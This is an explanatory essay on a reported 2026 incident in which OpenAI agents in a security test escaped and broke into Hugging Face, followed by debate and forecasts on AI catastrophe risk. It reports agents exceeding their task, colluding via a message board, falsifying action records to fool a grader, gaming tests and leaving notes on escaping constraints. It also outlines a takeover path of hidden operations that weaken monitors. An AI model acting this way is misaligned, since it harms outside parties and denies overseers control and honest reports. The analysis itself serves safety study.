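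Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. But of the 533 agents using the message board as the attack grew, more than 90 per cent soon joined in, and the investigators found none that had alerted a person.

Their inquiry had serious limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The investigators also relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although copies of the same model had joined the attack. They admitted that they might not have noticed if the model had misled them.

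Other companies have had milder incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. METR's frontier risk report of May 2026 covered agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to SuanNi's summary in *Can AI Go Rogue?*, the report found that agents often cheated to raise their scores and could secretly start small deployments of their own, but could not withstand a thorough investigation.

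### Three explanations

Amodei thinks an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused catastrophic damage. In his view, the July attack did little damage because the agents' capabilities were limited, and later models will be more capable.

Others blame OpenAI's carelessness. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at the company, said in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice would have prevented the incident. She thinks talk of rogue machines lets OpenAI escape responsibility while making its products look powerful. The security company Recorded Future called the incident a governance failure in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*.

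OpenAI's own account offers a good deal of support for this view. In these tests, the company had not applied the protections it uses for customers' models, and nothing was monitoring the agents' reasoning. It later found that adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could make agents over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym. But a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs so many agents. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and 700 joined the attack, the same reduction would still leave seven attackers, and in July a single request for help was enough to start the message board.

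The third explanation is that training taught the agents to pursue a score, and they had no goal beyond it. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that training rewarded this. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among the 198 (out of ExploitGym's 898) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. The agents may also have learned to cooperate in training, because OpenAI had taught its models to work together on some tasks.

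Vivek Haldar, who considers the incident mainly a systems problem, objects to descriptions of the agents as "giddy with excitement" or as having "sacrificed themselves". In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, he says he prefers the dry style of a crash report. His objection is fair, since an agent can produce the words "altruistic" and "sacrifice" without having any feelings. But whether or not the agents felt anything, hundreds of them abandoned their own tasks to join the attack, and a theory of their behaviour has to explain that.

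| Explanation | What it predicts for more capable models |
|---|---|
| Dangerous misalignment | Larger and better-hidden attacks, including outside tests, unless alignment improves |
| Negligence | Few incidents at careful companies, however capable the models are |
| Score-seeking | More inventive cheating wherever it seems to pay, ending when the task ends |

These explanations can all be partly true. Negligence explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why they tried to. Score-seeking explains that, but it doesn't make the agents harmless, because agents trying only to pass a test still broke into another company. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security.

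In September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, one of its models again got around safeguards and reached the internet. This counts against the negligence theory's claim that a few basic precautions would have been enough, although critics can reply that OpenAI was still being careless.

### From misbehaviour to catastrophe

Cotra wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In her scenario for the rest of the way, agents would first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, which she thinks they will probably be able to do within six months. They would bring newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to catch them. Meanwhile, the company would hand over more of its work to AI, until the hidden operation controlled the development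 of later models. If governments and armies had come to depend on those models, the agents could seize power.

An incident like July's could lead to an existential catastrophe in this way only if four conditions were met. Agents would need aims that outlast a single task, and enough capability to pursue them against opposition. People would have to miss the danger or fail to stop it, and the result would have to be permanent. Carlsmith reached his estimate by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a similar chain of events.

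#### Lasting aims

In July, one agent passed its notes to another that had a larger budget, so the project continued beyond a single run. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Reuters report that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's constraints. Reuters could not establish whether the notes were connected with the July attack.

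But the agents were still trying to pass a test. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared system in early July, it erased an earlier message board, and the agent that started the main July board did not know about the old one. Each new group of agents therefore developed the same habit again, rather than carrying out a plan that had survived since May. A recurring habit is less alarming than a lasting plan but harder to remove, because erasing the messages doesn't change the model.

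#### Capability

The agents found previously unknown security flaws, and by working together they achieved things that the investigators thought no single agent of similar ability could have done. They also got in one another's way and spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. In early July, agents used the shared system so heavily that it stopped working.

AI agents that took over computers would also still be far from taking over the world. One reader of Cotra's essay listed ways AI could overpower humanity, including robots, nuclear weapons and a biological agent, and thought most would not be available within six months. In Cotra's account, people would give the agents power before the agents tried to seize it, which partly answers this objection. That scenario depends on how quickly governments and armies come to rely on AI and whether they ensure that people can still overrule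 it.

#### Detection and test recognition

OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, more than nine weeks after the first message on the earlier board, which dates from 12 May. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on others. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know how serious that was.

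OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company had improved its monitoring by studying this incident, so detecting it is an easy test. The monitors also read the agents' written reasoning, which Pachocki considers less and less dependable. About 7 per cent of the agents whose records the investigators examined had falsified part of the record of their actions. The cases they found were small, obvious attempts to deceive the automatic grader rather than people.

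Good behaviour in tests is less reassuring if a model can tell that it is being tested, as OpenAI's Astra reportedly could about half the time. Suppose a model misbehaves in one in ten of the tests it doesn't recognise and never in those it does. If it recognised no tests, evaluators would need 29 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. If it recognised half of them at random, they could make up for this by running about twice as many, or 59. But recognition is unlikely to be random, because a convincing chance to take over a government is much harder to stage than an ordinary coding task. A model might recognise every test of the behaviour that matters most, in which case no number of good results would show that it was safe.

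The July agents knew that OpenAI was testing them and misbehaved anyway. OpenAI calls their reasoning about the grader "metagaming". Bad behaviour in a test therefore also needs careful interpretation, because a model might not behave that way in ordinary work, where there is no grader to fool. But some agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was a real company outside the test, and still attacked it.

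#### Response and irreversibility

OpenAI's first response failed. After agents overloaded the shared system on 4 July, the company repaired the weakness it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but a new message board appeared the next day. The later response worked, with Hugging Face locking the agents out on 13 July and OpenAI isolating the research model and pausing some of its training. OpenAI now expects staff to stop a suspicious run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

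The agents could be stopped partly because they ran on OpenAI's computers and the company didn't depend on them. It would be much harder to switch off agents that were running the company's security, or that had copied themselves to computers elsewhere. The known damage in July was also reversible, unlike the release of a virus. Hugging Face, for example, could cancel the stolen credentials.

### Biological misuse

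A biological attack could skip most of these steps, because a person would supply the aim and the AI would only need to help. The danger then depends on how much the AI helps. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI access completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

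This is evidence against the claim that mid-2025 AI models could enable novices to make bioweapons. It is much weaker evidence about late-2026 models, and it doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the risk from biological weapons is real but don't consider it specific to AI. They point out that information about such weapons is already widely available online. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend restricting dangerous materials and equipment and screening orders for them, which would hinder attackers whether or not they used AI. AI can also improve the screening.

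Those defences would help, but they would have to improve if AI made more people capable of an attack. If ten times as many people tried to order dangerous materials, suppliers would have to cut the share of these orders they miss by 90% to keep the number of successful orders the same.

### The normal-technology account

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the main rival to Cotra's account. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, over decades, with people and institutions remaining in control. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty.

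Narayanan and Kapoor argue that several ordinary obstacles would stop an AI system's misbehaviour from leading to catastrophe. Organisations don't give an AI system important decisions until it has proved reliable at smaller ones. If someone sent a robot to fetch paperclips quickly and it stole them, its owners would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory. Fields such as medicine adopt AI slowly because its faults are hard to find in advance. They cite a hospital system for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use.

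They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and note that defenders have an advantage because they can examine the inside of a model. They also want most protection to be outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, but email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud. They call this resilience, which means preparing to limit harm and recover from it. They think it will work better than restricting who can build powerful AI, partly because defenders need good models too. Google, for example, has used language models to find flaws in open-source software.

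The July incident supports part of this account. Hugging Face, an outside defender, caught the intrusion and said it had done so largely with its own AI. The agents' mistakes also fit the view that AI is less formidable than stories about superintelligence suggest.

But the incident also exposes a gap in their argument. Nobody had decided to trust the agents with Hugging Face's servers, so slow and careful adoption could not have kept them out. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that agents trained to maximise a single score would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the real world. Their example was an AI in a boat-racing game that kept circling to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. OpenAI used the same game to explain the July attack, in which its agents were ineffective, since they gained no marks, but still broke into a company.

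The AI Futures Project disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, and doubts that safety concerns strictly limit its adoption. The fastest adopters may be AI companies, which already use agents for much of their research, and Cotra's account begins inside such a company. *AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual early effects wouldn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies. It still accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, because slowing down would be dangerous if it weakened defenders while attackers kept improving.

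Resilience and pacing need not conflict. A short delay before the release of a new model could give software companies the time they need to repair the flaws that AI finds. The conflict is sharper over open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep these models available because they give more defenders good tools, but attackers can remove the safeguards and use the same models.

### Whether alignment is improving

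OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken or impossible task, or to stop, instead of looking for ways around it. It is also teaching them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. If the July agents were only seeking a score, the new training should help a great deal, because it changes what earns the score. But penalizing a model whenever someone catches it cheating might teach it to cheat less visibly.

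The evidence of improvement so far comes mostly from OpenAI, the company that had the incident. Its hundredfold reduction shows that instructions and software can restrain a model, but not that the model would behave well without them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer flagged many dangerous actions when run on records of the attack, which also shows better control rather than better alignment. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs caused such behaviour and whether a company's remedies would remove the cause. Until someone does that for the July incident, OpenAI can show that it has become better at stopping such agents, but not that its newer models are less inclined to misbehave in the same way.

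## What evidence would settle the question, and how past predictions fared

Even a complete explanation of the July attack would not settle whether AI will cause human extinction. Nobody could score a correct forecast of extinction, so both sides have to test their views on predictions that can be checked sooner, such as how fast AI will improve and how AI agents will behave. These tests are useful only if the two sides expect different results.

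### How far one incident should move a belief

Call a world high-risk if superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause a catastrophe there, and low-risk if it probably wouldn't. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone has a 5 per cent credence, or degree of belief, that our world is high-risk. She thinks a serious incident involving AI agents has a 60 per cent chance of happening this year in a high-risk world and a 30 per cent chance in a low-risk one. Then an incident happens. By Bayes' rule, her new credence should be

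(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.03 / 0.315 ≈ 9.5%

To see why, imagine 1,000 worlds, of which 50 are high-risk. Incidents happen in 30 of those 50, and in 285 of the 950 low-risk worlds. Only 30 of the 315 worlds with an incident are high-risk.

Her credence has nearly doubled, but she should still be about 90 per cent confident that the world is low-risk. If the year had passed without an incident, her credence should have fallen to 2.9 per cent, because anyone whose credence would rise after an incident has to lower it somewhat when none occurs.

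A second incident with the same odds would raise her credence to 17 per cent, and a third to 30 per cent, but only if the incidents were independent. If one flaw in training caused all three, she would learn little from the later ones.

Choosing the 60 and the 30 is the hard part. Someone who blames the July attack on OpenAI's carelessness might think the attack was equally likely in either kind of world, in which case it should not change his mind. Two reasonable people can therefore disagree more after the same event than they did before it.

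### An attempt to find the decisive questions

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Organisers from the institute that had run the 2022 forecasting tournament held it in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of the concerned participants.

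Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two tried to summarise each other's views. They also forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

The study defined such a catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. This definition excludes a future in which AI permanently rules billions of people.

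| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, so the debate itself seems to have changed few minds.

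Misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement well, since each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The two sides also disagreed about catastrophes that some people might survive. The concerned group gave a 32 per cent chance that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1 per cent.

#### The best cruxes

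A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the larger dispute. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 cruxes and tested the most promising. For each crux tested, participants estimated how likely an event was, usually by 2030, and how they would judge the risk if it happened.

The question expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The median concerned participant thought this 25 per cent likely and the median sceptic 1 per cent. If such capabilities were found, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise to 1 per cent, about ten times as high as if they weren't. If they weren't found, the concerned group would become slightly less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer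 would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 per cent.

That is disappointing but partly unavoidable, because people who are confident that the risk is tiny must also be confident that future evidence won't change their minds much. If someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent thought there was a 20 per cent chance that she would later put it at 1 per cent, her estimate today should already be at least 0.2 per cent.

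Evidence about alignment mattered most to the concerned group, while the sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Each group would also pay close attention to its own peers. The concerned group's median estimate would be 6 per cent if respected alignment researchers changed their minds by 2030, and 32 per cent if they didn't. The sceptics would look instead to whether superforecasters changed their minds. Trusting people whose reasoning one knows may be sensible, but a group can be slow to respond to evidence if everyone waits for their peers to change their minds.

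Participants did not even agree on whether some evidence should raise or lower their estimates. One question was about two AI disasters, the second deadlier than the first. When the concerned group spent about ten minutes on it, their median estimate of the probability of catastrophe if the disasters happened rose to 37 per cent. When they spent about an hour on a more carefully worded version, it fell to 17 per cent. They may have thought that such disasters would frighten governments into acting, although the change in wording may also have affected their answers.

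#### Whether the failure to persuade counts as evidence

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. He argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, so the failure of the arguments for concern about AI to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that they are wrong too. Another reader had suggested that the concerned side must use such arguments because it predicts something with no precedent, whereas sceptics can point to history. The lack of precedent explains why the arguments are long, but it doesn't make them more reliable.

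The objection would be stronger if adversarial collaborations usually changed people's minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in others, found that only about 34 per cent reported a change of belief, while 24 per cent reported none and 41 per cent gave complicated answers. The 2023 study also had just 22 participants, who were chosen because they disagreed, so it is weak evidence about how most informed people would respond.

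The groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. Much of their dispute is therefore about speed, and some forecasts about speed can now be checked.

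### How the concerned have done

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measurable progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. SWE-bench Verified, in the table, tests the ability to fix faults in real software.

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
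|---|---|
| Best score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| A company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI was, in October |
| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |

The forecasters graded themselves, which is a reason for caution, but they could have used a more flattering method. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given a pace of 75 or 84 per cent. They also judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on schedule. Some of those were too vague to be proved wrong, such as the claim that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable.

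At 65 per cent of the original pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the AI Futures Project put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, then expected full automation of coding in 2029. By November 2026, Mother Jones was quoting him as saying that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all". Forecasters should revise their dates when they learn something, but a shift of two years earlier within months is a reason not to plan around a single year.

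METR's report on Anthropic contributed to such revisions. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that the report put progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and METR's main figure for Anthropic was also 1.9. But METR measured the rise in benchmark scores from every cause at one company, so the match is partly a coincidence.

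Kokotajlo also made earlier predictions in "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of the next five years that he wrote in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praised it for getting nearly everything right. It did predict that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, which happened in 2022, and it predicted a flood of AI propaganda that failed to appear. Scott Alexander, who wrote the praise, also helped write *AI 2027*, but anyone can check the predictions.

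Another forecast, *Situational Awareness*, predicted in 2024 that AI would match human abilities in every area by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of its major predictions and found three on track, two open, two too early to judge and one clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade.

#### Alarms about harm

Fear of propaganda also led to the best-known false alarm in the field. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, because it worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released the model that November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had never said that GPT-2 might cause a catastrophe, and it described the delay partly as practice for stronger models. Still, the danger was much smaller than the publicity suggested.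 Second Thoughts quotes a member of the *AI 2027* team admitting more recently that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

These cases suggest that people worried about AI have been better at predicting what it will be able to do than what people will do with it. A model that can write convincing lies doesn't change an election unless someone distributes the lies and voters believe them. Warnings that go straight from an ability to a disaster leave out steps like these.

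However, people worried about AI don't all make the same mistakes. Anthropic predicted very powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at only about 6 per cent, although Redwood works on AI safety. According to thezvi, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which now looks too low for research at Anthropic.

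### How the unconcerned have done

Superforecasters made the opposite error about AI. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 have now resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the progress that actually occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
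| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, comprehension of long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too cautious, but the experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Faster general progress would raise all four scores together, so it is safer to treat them as closer to a single result, which would favour the experts' view of AI progress by perhaps three to one. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour that view by about 65 to 1.

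The experts' advantage did not extend to other subjects. Experts on climate technology also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but the superforecasters were closer to the truth. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for hydrogen. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

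Individual critics have underestimated AI too, as Steven Pinker did with language models. But sceptics have also been right. In a randomised trial, METR found that experienced programmers took longer to complete their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Forecasters surveyed about progress in 2025 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 88 per cent by the end of the year, but it reached 81.

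Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can expect powerful AI to arrive late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they may think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. It gives Mechanize as an example. High benchmark scores can't refute this view, even when they beat forecasts, but evidence that AI can finish long jobs in ordinary companies would.

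### What a good forecast of capability shows about catastrophe

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between the accuracy of participants' short-range forecasts and their concern about extinction. So far, a forecaster's record on these questions is little help in deciding whose P(doom) to believe.

In the 2023 collaboration, the median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. If nearly all the risk comes from AI of that kind, their final estimates imply that, once developed, it would have about a 0.13 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe according to the sceptics and 23 per cent according to the concerned group. Its arrival alone would therefore resolve almost none of the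 disagreement. Its arrival by 2030 would be stronger evidence, because the sceptics were counting on a long time to prepare.

Predictions about how AI behaves are more relevant, but they may not settle the question either. The concerned group put the chance of evidence of misalignment by 2030 at 40 per cent, while the sceptics put it at 1 per cent. Whether or not the July attack meets the study's criteria, the sceptics said such evidence would raise their median estimate only from 0.15 to 0.25 per cent. They were optimistic mainly because killing everyone is very hard and they thought people would respond in time. Their estimate would rise to 0.75 per cent if experts came to expect weapons or other technologies capable of causing extinction, and would otherwise be 0.19 per cent.

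People who worry about AI catastrophe correctly expected rapid progress, which is a reason to reconsider dismissing their warnings as naive about technology. But this supports only part of their argument. They still need evidence that very capable AI would have harmful aims and that people could not contain it.

### Failed doomsday prophecies

One sceptic in the 2023 study compared the concerned group's scenarios to Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, which is a good reason to demand evidence from anyone who predicts it again. But the predictions failed for different reasons, and some of the warnings helped prevent the harm they described.

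In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever emergency measures governments took. Famines killed millions that decade, far fewer than he predicted. New varieties of wheat and rice were already raising harvests when he wrote. Ehrlich had said it was too late to prevent the deaths, so his forecast was wrong even if his warning helped prevent them.

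The warning about the ozone layer, by contrast, proved correct. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed to restrict the gases two years later, and the layer is now slowly recovering. The prediction should not be counted as a failure, because the worst was avoided by acting on it.

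Y2K falls between these cases. The world spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, and programmers repaired many real faults. Yet Italy and South Korea, which had prepared much less than the United States, also had few serious failures. Some of the spending was probably unnecessary, although those countries benefited from software that American companies had fixed.

Comparing countries makes it possible to judge Y2K. No such comparison is possible for human extinction, because there is only one world, but smaller harms can be compared across companies. If companies with weak precautions have many serious incidents and careful companies have few, the precautions probably work. If both have few, the warnings were probably exaggerated.

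A slowdown would make it harder to judge later whether estimates of doom were exaggerated. If governments slow AI and no disaster follows, supporters will credit the slowdown and critics will say there was never any danger. Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating in advance what they expect with a slowdown and without one.

### What to look for by 2030

People on both sides can also say now which results would change their minds, just as the *Situational Awareness* scorecard lists what would change each of its verdicts. The table's percentages for AI copying itself and for AI disasters come from the 2023 collaboration, and those for Nick Bostrom's judgement come from the 2022 tournament. The other entries follow from each side's arguments, since neither has published a forecast in those terms. Sarma and colleagues suggested the test involving multi-week software projects as a trigger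 for governments to reconsider their plans.

The results on research and software are mainly evidence about how soon powerful AI could arrive, while those on agents and viruses are more direct evidence about how dangerous it would be.

| What to observe, and when | What the concerned expect | What sceptics expect | Which result should move whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027: rate of progress at several companies, including unreleased models | It keeps rising, and not only at Anthropic | It stays steady, or falls as spending levels off | If several companies accelerate, sceptics should expect powerful AI sooner. If none does, the concerned should expect it later. |
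| End of 2027: share of AI research that AI does with little supervision | Most of it at the leading companies | People still choose the experiments and do the hardest work | A share above half should move sceptics. A long stall below that should move the concerned. |
| End of 2028: AI completes software projects lasting several weeks in ordinary companies | Routinely | Often in tests, rarely in real work | Routine success should move people who distrust benchmarks. Continued failure should move people who rely on them. |
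| End of 2028: outside investigations of incidents at careful companies | Agents deceive people and pursue aims that outlast a task | A few agents cheat, and stop when the task ends | Lasting, hidden aims should make sceptics much more worried. Their absence in more capable models should reassure the concerned, unless the models can recognise tests. |
| End of 2028: a new randomised trial of novices doing virus-related laboratory work | AI helps them a great deal | AI helps little, because practical skill is the obstacle | A large effect should raise sceptics' estimates of biological risk. Another result close to zero should lower the concerned group's. |
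| By 2030: METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% likely | 1% likely | If it happens, the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe rises about tenfold. If it doesn't, the concerned group's falls slightly. |
| By 2030: two AI disasters, the second deadlier | 5 to 9% likely | About 0.2% likely | If they happen, sceptics should become more worried, and the concerned should too unless governments respond well. If they don't, few people should move, since both sides thought them unlikely. |
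| By 2030: Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence exists | 9% likely, according to domain experts | 1% likely, according to superforecasters | If he does, superforecasters should rethink how much time people have to prepare. If he doesn't, neither group should move much. |
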